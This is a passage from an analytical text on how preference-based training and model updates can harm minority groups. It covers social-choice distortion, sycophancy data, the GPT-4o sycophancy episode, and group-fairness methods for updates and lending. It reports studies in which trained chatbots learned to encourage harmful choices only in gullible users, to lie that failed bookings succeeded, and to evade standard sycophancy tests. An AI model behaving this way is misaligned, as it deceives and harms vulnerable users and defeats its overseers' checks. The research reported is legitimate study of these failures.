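They also proved that no method can always recover average welfare from such votes, even with unlimited data. For example, if the minority lost only 0.2 units from flattery, average welfare would rise by 0.88 units instead of falling by 1.1, but the votes would be the same.

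### How far average welfare can fall

Real voters are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency contains information. Someone who barely prefers flattery will sometimes vote for the plain answer, while someone with their savings at stake rarely votes the wrong way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, included this by giving each user their own Bradley-Terry formula:

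probability that a user chooses a over b = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(a) − u(b)))

Here u is the value of an answer to that user, from 0 to 1, and β (beta) measures how reliably votes follow value. To fit the flattery example to this scale, we divide every gain and loss by 20. The majority then values flattery at 0.05 and the plain answer at 0, while the minority values flattery at 0 and the plain answer at 1.

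| β | Flattery's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% |
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 20 | 65.8% |
| Votes always follow value | 90% |

When votes are very noisy, the plain answer wins because the minority's strong preference for it shows in the votes, while the majority's slight preference for the other answer hardly does. When voters are more reliable, the result is worse, because the majority's weak preferences then count almost as much as the minority's strong ones.

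Gölz and colleagues judge a training method by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. The best possible distortion is 1. In the example, the plain answer has an average value of 0.1 and flattery has 0.045, so a method that selects flattery achieves less than half the possible average value.

Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

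(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For β = 10, this is about 5. The proof relies on a small minority with a lot at stake. Suppose 4.8 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. At β = 10, either answer is equally likely to win any comparison, so the votes don't show which answer is special. But the special answer's average value is 0.048, five times that of any other answer.

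Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee by choosing a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. If it must also stay close to the original model, its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) attributes that exponential result to a special case, in which the answers people compare differ greatly from those the original model tends to produce. If the two sets of answers match and training limits extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers can therefore avoid the worst outcomes by asking people to compare answers from the model they are about to train.

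These guarantees concern average welfare, which can rise while a minority loses. If the 10 per cent lost only 5 units each from flattery, average welfare would rise by 0.4 units. A developer who knew everyone's exact gains and losses and wanted the highest average would choose flattery.

### What real votes contain

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found both problems in the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. They estimated each person's preferences and calculated how different ways of combining them would affect everyone. Both RLHF and a method that maximised average welfare left some people worse off than if the chatbot had picked between the answers at random.

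"Worse off" here means that people got answers they would have voted against, so the results are evidence of conflicting preferences, not of injuries. Wojtowicz and colleagues also made the simplifying assumption that 15 features of the answers could represent everyone's preferences.

A flattering answer that wins 90 per cent of votes is an extreme case. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly people favour agreeable answers in three datasets of human votes. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three. The gap between the two shares of comparisons was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

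Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. For false claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment voters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether voters reward flattery therefore depends a great deal on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

Many developers now use language models instead of people to score answers, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. The researchers picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often.

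### When the users who lose are the ones who approve

In the flattery example, the users who are harmed disapprove of the harmful answer. The problem is harder when they approve of it, for instance because it encourages something they already want to do. A chatbot with information about its users can then earn more approval by giving harmful answers only to those users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce this behaviour. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave its answers the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

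At first, every simulated user gave ratings that a chatbot could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful. When a travel booking failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error.

Williams and colleagues then gave most of the therapy users background descriptions implying that they made their own decisions. These users rated sound advice highly. The remaining users seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement highly. Even when these users were only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. The descriptions did not have to say that a user was gullible, because the model could learn from other differences between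 the two groups.

Training favoured whatever got good ratings, and distinguishing between the groups got better ratings than treating them alike. The model therefore learned to distinguish between them, even though nobody instructed it to look for vulnerable people.

Checks that average over all conversations can easily miss this harm. If the model behaved harmfully in every conversation with the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable and in no others, 98 per cent of its conversations would still be normal. A standard test might find no problem, since its questions lack the signs that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored about the same as before training.

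The remedies tested were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Another remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the travel setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the second model was less likely to flag as harmful.

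The study's obvious weakness is that its users were not real. Real vulnerable people may rate harmful encouragement less highly, or may be harder for a model to recognise. The result is still relevant to any developer who trains on user ratings. Using paid raters carries less of this risk, because a model usually has no information about the rater and cannot adapt to their individual weaknesses.

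### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users five months later, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training.

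Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

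OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model was too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

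The comparison between versions could not have revealed harm to people who liked the answers that harmed them, because a thumbs-up for bad advice counted in the update's favour.

It is not known how many people the update harmed or whether some groups suffered more than others, and OpenAI's accounts give no figures for either. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare harm could have affected many people, though the number of users alone doesn't show that it did.

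Published examples do not settle the question. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, cites a Bloomberg report in which ChatGPT praised hunger to a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. The example is good evidence of how the model could respond to someone who has one, but not that it harmed such a person.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users described an emotional dependence on ChatGPT's validation and thought that isolated people and those with mental health problems were most at risk. These are opinions about who is vulnerable, not measurements, and they are not specifically about the April update.

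Restoring the old version did not solve the wider problem of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. It also found that sycophancy increased people's trust in the models.

### Protecting the people who do worst

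One remedy is a *max-min* rule, which chooses the model whose worst-off user or group does best, instead of the model with the highest average. In the flattery example, the rule selects the plain answer, because nobody then loses 20 units. But it would also select the plain answer if the minority lost only 1 unit each, even though flattery would then raise average welfare by 0.8 units.

A less strict version maximizes average welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum level. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that this amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. If flattery raises welfare by 1 unit for each of the 90% of users in the majority and lowers it by 5 units for each of the 10% in the minority, the majority's gain (0.9 × 1) outweighs the minority's loss (0.1 × 5). Raising the minority's weight from 0.1 to 0.18 makes the two equal, and above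 that the plain answer scores higher.

Among the 2,387 people in their data, these minimum levels removed the largest losses. Average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mainly because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people left everyone else worse off. A developer has to decide how much the majority should give up for a few people with unusual tastes. A sacrifice is easier to justify when those few would otherwise suffer real harm, but a developer can't tell from votes alone whether people would be harmed by a result or would just dislike it.

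Developers can apply the max-min idea to groups by giving more weight in training to whichever group the model currently fits worst. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that this limits only the training loss of the worst-fitted group, so any other group can still be far from the best it could have had. They propose a method that compares each group with its own best option and can give different groups different answers.

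They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and expertise. Each person contributed one simulated vote, and the ratings served as the measure of welfare. In a second test, a language model playing different people rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table gives the distortion for the group that did worst.

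| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Brodkey and colleagues' method | 1.08 | 1.07 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group would have got 28 per cent more value from its best option. In the coffee test, training one policy for everyone raised average satisfaction above that of random choice but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues' method had the lowest distortion for every group they examined.

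The method requires developers to name the groups in advance and to know which ones each user belongs to, during training and afterwards. The guarantee for each group depends on the number of votes from that group, so providing it for a group that makes up 2 per cent of users takes about 50 times as many total votes as providing it for the whole population.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues tried to avoid having to know the groups in advance. They sorted 60 simulated voters into clusters with similar preferences and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points, and accuracy rose for all three groups.

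This is weak evidence for the method because the single reward model was easy to beat. It was right only 46.9 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Gopinadh and colleagues also call one group the majority, although each group had 20 voters.

### Modelling disagreement

A reward model can also record how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, each answer has a mean and a variance, and

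probability that a beats b = Φ((mean of a − mean of b) / √(variance of a + variance of b))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. Developers can then train a chatbot to prefer answers that score well even near the bottom of their range, which makes it avoid answers that some people strongly reject.

They tested this on votes from two sets of people, one asked to choose the more helpful answer and the other the less harmful one. The reward models had no information about which instruction a voter had received. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, compared with 13.4 per cent for the best of the cautious models. That cautious model was slightly less accurate at identifying the more helpful answer to harmless requests, at 66.2 per cent compared with 68.2 per cent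 for the ordinary model.

It is harder to protect a minority of users this way. If flattery wins 90 per cent of comparisons with the plain answer, then under the formula its mean must exceed the plain answer's by about 1.28 times the combined spread. Many combinations of means and variances satisfy this, and none of them shows that the minority lost 20 units. Votes on other answers could help identify flattery as divisive, but a chatbot that is cautious about divisive answers might also avoid harmless ones, such as jokes.

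### Personalisation and its risks

If people want different things, a chatbot could learn what each person prefers. OpenAI promised more personalisation after the GPT-4o update, including a choice of personalities. This would help users who disagree about style, for example about whether ChatGPT should reply in their dialect.

Reward models are not yet very good at predicting individual preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right less than 76 per cent of the time in each subject area, and larger models were not reliably better. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would often misjudge what users want, probably most often those with unusual preferences.

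Better predictions would not remove the danger that Williams and colleagues identified. Their model was in effect personalised, since it learned which users would reward encouragement and encouraged only them. Personalisation protects the minority in the flattery example because they vote against the harmful answer, but it can expose other people to harmful answers that they approve of.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a milder form of this in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, designed to tempt a chatbot into agreeing, and tested the models' responses with and without background information. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A long text unrelated to any user slightly lowered the rate, so the length of the added material did not cause the increase.

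Including earlier conversations also increased inappropriate agreement, even when those conversations came from a different invented user. So some of the effect comes from personal conversation in general rather than knowledge of the particular user.

The effect does not always occur. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles often increased agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building them. Background information about users did not increase sycophancy in GPT-5.1. In 2025, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general increase.

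A developer can limit the risk by letting users choose a chatbot's tone while training it to give everyone the same facts and warnings. But some people need different advice. Someone with a history of addiction may need a warning that would be pointless for others, and the chatbot can give it only if it knows about that history. It may use that information to protect the person or to please them, depending on what its training rewards. Ratings given immediately after an answer are a poor guide, because the person may not yet know whether the advice was good. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should capture some delayed effects, but not harm that users never connect with the chatbot.

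## Updating a model without making a named group worse

Overall scores and ratings, which OpenAI mainly relied on before the GPT-4o update, can miss losses confined to a small group. To find such losses in advance, a developer has to run the old and new models on the same cases and compare the results group by group.

### Finding the groups where two models differ

Chouldechova and G'Sell, who compared COMPAS with a simple count of prior offences, also developed a way to find the subgroups in which the choice of model matters most. The method uses only the two models' predictions, the actual outcomes and some facts about each person, so it works even if a company keeps its model secret.

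In the recidivism example, the method compares the false positive rates of Black and white defendants. When the model changes, a group's false positive rate changes by the share of its non-reoffenders who are newly flagged, minus the share who are newly cleared. Suppose 12 per cent of Black non-reoffenders are newly flagged and 5 per cent are newly cleared, so their rate rises by 7 percentage points. If the rate for white defendants falls by 2 points, the rate for Black defendants has risen by 9 points relative to it.

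The software then tests whether this movement varies by traits such as age, sex and the seriousness of the charge. It splits the defendants by the trait with the strongest evidence of variation, then repeats the test within each subgroup. It stops when the subgroups become too small or no statistically significant variation remains, and merges subgroups that differ too little to matter in practice. In the Florida data, it found seven subgroups defined by sex, age and type of charge, and the figure for all defendants described them poorly.

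In their hypothetical lending example, Chouldechova and G'Sell used census data and treated an income above $50,000 as a sign that someone would qualify for a loan. They compared a random forest with a second one that also used race and marital status. The second model approved more men and more women overall. Among unmarried people with a college education, it considerably narrowed the gap between men and women, but largely because it approved far fewer men.

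A developer who looks only at gaps could mistake that for progress. The gap would not change if both groups' false positive rates rose by 10 points. To detect harm, the developer also needs to know how each subgroup's results changed from the old model to the new one.

### Counting negative flips

Negative flips, the cases that a new model newly misjudges, lower its accuracy. Positive flips, which the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, raise it:

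change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured how common negative flips are in image classification. It compared two copies of a 152-layer network, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the test pictures. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2 per cent of pictures without improving accuracy. Even replacing a much older network, AlexNet, with the 152-layer one produced negative flips on 3 per cent of pictures.

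Yan and colleagues count negative flips as a share of all cases, while some other researchers count them as a share of the cases the old model got right. The choice can change how groups compare. Suppose the old model was right about 90 of 100 people in one group and 50 of 100 in another, and the new model gets five of those people wrong in each group. The rate is 5 per cent for both groups by the first measure, but 5.6 and 10 per cent by the second.

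Yan and colleagues proposed *focal distillation* to reduce negative flips. During training, the new model is penalised when its outputs differ from the old model's. The penalty is heavier on cases the old model got right, so the new model can differ more where the old one was wrong. The table gives their results for retraining the same type of network on ImageNet.

| Method | New model's error | Negative flips |
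|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on cases the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Averaging many networks, old and new | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Averaging worked best, but the combined model had about 16 times as many parameters, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical at large scale. Simply giving extra weight to examples the old model got right was unreliable, and on a collection of wildlife pictures it raised negative flips from 7.8 to 11.1 per cent.

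An update can harm a small group even when the overall rate of negative flips is low. If negative flips affect 20 of 1,000 people, or 2 per cent, and all 20 belong to a group of 50, the new model has newly misjudged 40 per cent of that group. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), some researchers have trained models under a limit on the rate of negative flips. A developer could set a separate limit for each group, given enough cases from each.

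### Regressions between language model versions

Companies that build products on a language model often switch to the next version by changing one line of code. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested how such a switch affects one common use, grading how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model, and compared each model's grades with human grades on two test sets.

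| Update | Grades matching human ones | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0 → 35.9%; 23.8 → 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8 → 54.1%; 58.8 → 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45.0 → 46.7%; 51.6 → 51.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8 → 35.6%; 60.3 → 38.7% | 28.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe the last column as shares of the grades that the old model got right. That cannot be correct for GPT-5 Mini, whose accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The old model got about 58 of every 100 grades right, so losing 28 per cent of those would lower accuracy by at most 16 points. The figures make sense as shares of all grades.

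The result also depended on the instructions. When the models were told to work through a list of questions about each passage, GPT-5 Mini matched human grades more often than its predecessor, and negative flips fell to 11.5 per cent. A general benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for testing an update in the product that will use it.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six updates of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points, but after every update the new model got some questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

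Sheng and Lu looked for ways to detect negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, without knowing the right answer. Low confidence in the new model was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions, while measures of how much the two models' outputs differed were often more useful for programming and harder mathematics. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of cases back to the old model. In one of the updates, this recovered 29 per cent of the negative flips on a programming test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Elsewhere there was often no clear gain, because the old model also failed on some cases that the new one had got right.

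Neither study divides its cases by type of user, so it is unknown whether these losses fell more heavily on some people than others.

### An update rule that repairs earlier groups

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a way to update a model without undoing earlier improvements for particular groups. Bias bounties are named after the bug bounties that software companies pay to outsiders who find security flaws. An outsider submits a rule that identifies the members of a group and a model that predicts better for them than the current one. Requiring a better model screens out groups for which nobody can improve the predictions, such as blurred photographs.

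The developer tests each submission on *held-out data*, cases that nobody used for training. It accepts the submission if

group's share of all cases × fall in the group's error ≥ a fixed threshold

The fall in the overall error is the group's share of the population multiplied by the fall in the group's own error, so a smaller group needs a larger improvement to produce the same overall fall. After accepting a submission, the developer uses the new model for members of the group and the existing model for everyone else.

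Updating a model for one group can make an overlapping group worse off. Suppose a lender has 1,000 held-out applicants and a model that is wrong about 20 per cent of the applicants in every group. The lender accepts any change that removes at least six errors. Someone submits a better model for the 200 rural applicants, then someone else submits one for the 100 self-employed applicants. A third submission covers the 300 young applicants, 100 of whom are rural. None of the self-employed applicants are young or rural.

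| Errors after each step | Rural (200) | Self-employed (100) | Young (300) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| Rural model added | 20 | 20 | 50 | 180 |
| Self-employed model added | 20 | 8 | 50 | 168 |
| Young model added | 28 | 8 | 30 | 148 |
| Rural group repaired | 20 | 8 | 22 | 140 |

The model for young applicants makes 20 fewer errors overall, so the lender accepts it. But it makes 18 errors instead of 10 on young rural applicants, which raises the rural group's error rate from 10 to 14 per cent.

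The lender therefore checks every group it has already named against every earlier version of the whole system. Rural applicants had eight fewer errors before the last change, enough to pass the threshold. The lender adds a new first rule that sends rural applicants back to the version before that change, while young applicants from towns keep the new model.

The result is a *pointer decision list*, a list of rules in which some entries point back to earlier versions of the model instead of copying them. In this example, the repair also helps young people as a group. In other cases, a repair might hurt another named group, and the lender would then repair the model for that group too. The process eventually ends because every accepted change lowers the overall error.

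### What the guarantee requires

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every named group satisfies

error now ≤ lowest error under any earlier version + ε / group's share

where ε (epsilon) is a tolerance that the developer chooses, and the threshold for accepting a change is three quarters of it. In the example, the threshold is six errors per 1,000, so ε is 0.008. The rural group, with 20 per cent of applicants, could lose up to 4 percentage points compared with its best earlier version. A group with 1 per cent of applicants could lose 80 points, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

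The proof also requires a lot of data, because it has to hold however cleverly people choose their submissions after seeing earlier results. With this ε, 1,000 submissions and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 2.6 billion held-out cases. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention techniques that would cut this to roughly a tenth. Their experiments used between about 4,400 and 39,400 held-out people, so they illustrate how the rule behaves in practice, but with far less data than the proof requires.

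Those experiments started with a deliberately crude model and used census data to predict outcomes such as employment and income. Up to 11 groups, defined by race, sex or age, were introduced one at a time. Once the rule had accepted a group, the model's error on that group never rose in the held-out data.

When Globus-Harris and colleagues introduced the groups in a different order in New York, the final overall error changed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the final error for Black people changed by 6.5 points. The held-out data included about 4,800 Black people, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The guarantee prevents a named group's error from rising much, but it doesn't ensure that the group ends up with the lowest error it could have had.

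In a simplified version, 83 students worked in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams cut the overall error from 28.0 to 16.7 per cent in 15 steps, but almost all the improvement came from using separate models for men and women. Later groups, such as estate agents and office clerks, barely changed the overall error. Teams that combined their own judgement with automatic searches did better than those that used only automatic searches.

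The rule also requires that the held-out cases resemble the people the model will serve, and that the developer know each person's group whenever the model makes a prediction. A US lender could not legally use the rule to protect a racial group directly, because it would have to choose a model according to each applicant's race. It could still use groups defined by permitted variables, such as people with thin credit files.

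A bounty cannot supply missing information either. When Blattner and Nelson trained separate credit models for minority and other applicants, accuracy hardly changed, so a bounty submission for minority applicants would probably have failed. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that an error that stays high after many attempts to lower it is a sign that the developer needs better data.

### Multiaccuracy and worst-group training

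Kim and colleagues' method does not require anyone to label the groups. It aims for *multiaccuracy*, meaning that a model's predictions are neither too high nor too low on average for any group that a chosen auditor can identify. The auditor is a simple model trained to predict the main model's errors. If it finds a pattern in them, the method adjusts the predictions where the pattern applies, and repeats this until the auditor finds no substantial pattern.

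They tested this on a program that identified gender from photographs. The auditor had no data on race or gender, but the error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8 to 12.5 per cent on one set of pictures.

Its protection for groups that the original model served well is looser than that of the pointer decision list. The "do-no-harm" guarantee is

new error ≤ 3 × old error + a tolerance

so a group's error could rise from 5 to 15 per cent without violating it. Kim and colleagues call this bound very pessimistic, but some losses did occur. On a second set of pictures, the error for women fell from 23.1 to 11.3 per cent while the error for men rose from 0.7 to 3.2. A pointer decision list with men as a named group would have checked for such a rise and repaired it if it passed the threshold.

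*Worst-group training* instead changes how the developer trains a single model. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) explains that this method minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest, by giving more weight to groups with high losses as training proceeds.

The standard version requires a group label for every training case. Lokhande and colleagues adapted it for data in which some people have not disclosed their group. Their method trains against the assignment of these people to groups that makes the worst group's loss highest, among the assignments that fit the groups' approximate sizes. This does not require guessing any individual's actual race or gender.

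Worst-group training does not compare the new model with the old one. If the old model was wrong about 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another, a new model that is wrong about 20 per cent of each counts as an improvement, although the second group's error rate has doubled. Large classifiers can also memorise their training cases, which leaves the method with no training errors to correct.

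### Groups that are unnamed or too small

A pointer decision list protects a group only after someone names it. In the Oregon test, the error for a group combining Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders rose significantly when models for young and middle-aged people were added to the rule. Nobody had yet submitted a model for the combined group. The held-out data contained only about 110 of its members, so some of the measured rise may have been due to chance.

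One answer is to name many groups, but their number grows quickly when they overlap. A developer with data on ten yes-or-no traits can define 59,048 groups, since a definition can require each trait, exclude it or ignore it. Tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level would wrongly show a change in about 5 of every 100 groups whose true error had not changed. A search like the one by Chouldechova and G'Sell reduces this problem by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Checking any subgroup it finds on fresh cases is also wise.

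Globus-Harris and colleagues had software search for groups. Across 13 states and 11 demographic groups, the error averaged 1.8 points higher than when they had named those groups themselves, although it was lower for some groups, including women and Black people. The groups the software found were also hard to describe in words.

Small groups are a more basic problem. If a model is wrong about a share p of n people drawn at random, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

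1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model has a measured error rate of 10 per cent in a test on 100 people, the margin of error is 5.9 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent. With 10,000 people, the margin is 0.6 points. A developer needs four times as many people to halve the margin.

Testing both models on the same people helps, because the comparison depends only on the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that among 100 people the new model makes six new errors and corrects two old ones, which raises the error rate by four percentage points. If new errors and corrections were equally likely, eight changes would split at least this unevenly 29 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of harm. The same four-point rise among 10,000 people, with 600 new errors and 200 corrections, would be overwhelming evidence. A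 developer that finds no significant loss for a group of 100 has therefore not established that the update is safe for that group. It can collect more cases, or keep the old model for the group until it has them.

### Levelling down

Critics of fairness rules often object that a developer can close a gap between groups by serving the better-off group worse. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. If a model is wrong about 10 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, a developer could equalise the error rates by adding random errors for A, which would not help anyone in B.

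The objection applies to rules that require equal error rates, but not to every rule that protects groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that no group does better under an equal-error model than under the model with the lowest possible worst-group error, if the developer chooses both from the same set of models. Suppose the best equal-error model is wrong for 18 per cent of every group. The model that minimises the worst group's error can't have a worst-group error above 18 per cent, because the developer could have chosen the equal-error model instead. The other groups' errors are no higher than the worst group's, so they can't exceed 18 per cent either.

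A rule that no named group may become worse off also prevents levelling down, because adding errors for group A would break the rule. A pointer decision list can follow this rule without preventing improvements for other groups, because any group that an update would make worse off can keep the earlier version.

But a no-worse rule allows gaps between groups to grow. It would allow an update that cut A's error rate from 20 to 5 per cent and B's from 20 to 19. It also compares the new model only with the old one, even if the old one treated some people badly. A developer who thinks B's old error rate was unfair would need a reason beyond this rule to spend money on reducing it.

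Limiting errors also doesn't prevent losses caused by more accurate sorting. In the Reds and Blues example, the new model raised the Blues' interest rate but would pass every accuracy test described here. To detect such losses, a lender has to compare approvals and prices as well as errors.

### What equal treatment can cost

Equalising a model's performance across groups sometimes reduces overall accuracy very little. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four programmes with a fixed number of places: mental health outreach to people at risk of going to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San José, support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and help for school projects seeking donations in the United States.

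Rodolfa and colleagues measured the share of people or cases in need that each programme would reach in each group. Before any adjustment, the share reached by the mental health model was at least 50 per cent higher for white people than for non-white people, and the largest gap for students was about 250 per cent. The researchers then set a separate cutoff for each group to bring these shares closer together, kept the number of places the same, and tested the cutoffs on later data.

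The adjustment greatly reduced the gaps. In all four settings, the share of places that went to people or cases in need changed by at most one percentage point, and no change was statistically significant. The changes were probably small because the adjustment mostly replaces people just above the old cutoff with people just below it, whose predicted need is almost the same. This may also be why a separate cutoff for lower-income neighbourhoods cost the simulated lender so little profit.

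These results are good evidence that fairness does not always require a large loss of accuracy, but they do not show that the loss is always small. It should be larger where equal results require very different cutoffs.

An adjustment that barely reduces accuracy can still matter a great deal to the people who lose their places. Suppose a programme has 500 places, and 250 go to people who need them both before and after the adjustment. If it now reaches 20 more people in need from one group, it must reach 20 fewer from the others. Because the number of places is fixed, no choice of cutoffs could achieve this and let everyone who had a place keep it.

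## Whether a loss that nobody intended is a wrong

People who lose a loan or pay more because of a better model have lost something, but it does not follow that anyone has wronged them. A lender could defend itself with a short argument:

1. Lenders should treat people according to their actual risk.
2. The new model estimates that risk better than the old one did.
3. Nobody aimed at the group that lost.
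4. Therefore the people who lost have no complaint.

This defence is most persuasive when the loss comes from more accurate sorting, because the borrower's old price depended on the lender's ignorance. But each of its premises has exceptions.

### Paying for one's own risk

The best argument for pricing by risk is that the old model made safer borrowers pay too much. It put two borrowers with true risks of 5 and 15 per cent at 10 per cent, so on a one-year loan with no recovery after a default, a break-even lender charged both of them 11.1 per cent. For every $100 it lent, the lender could expect $105.56 back from the safer borrower and $94.44 from the riskier one. The safer borrower was covering the $5.56 expected loss on the other's loan without having agreed to it. Many of these safer borrowers belong to the group that does worse on average under the more accurate model. In the mortgage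 simulation, about half of Black borrowers had a lower predicted risk under the random forest, and returning to the old model would take that gain away.

A critic can reply that risk often reflects past injustice. A family may have little wealth because lenders once refused to serve its neighbourhood. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty not to compound injustice, and that they compound it when they use the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to treat its victim worse. An insurer would do this if it charged a woman more because her husband's violence made her more likely to die.

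The defender can answer that the lender did not commit the earlier wrong. If society owes these borrowers something, taxpayers should pay for it, rather than the safe borrowers who happen to use the same lender. Cheap credit is also poor compensation for someone who then defaults. These are good reasons to prefer public remedies where they exist. Where none exist, the victims are left with the losses from a wrong that others committed. Hellman treats the duty as one reason to weigh against others, so its weight depends partly on how much avoiding the harm would cost the lender.

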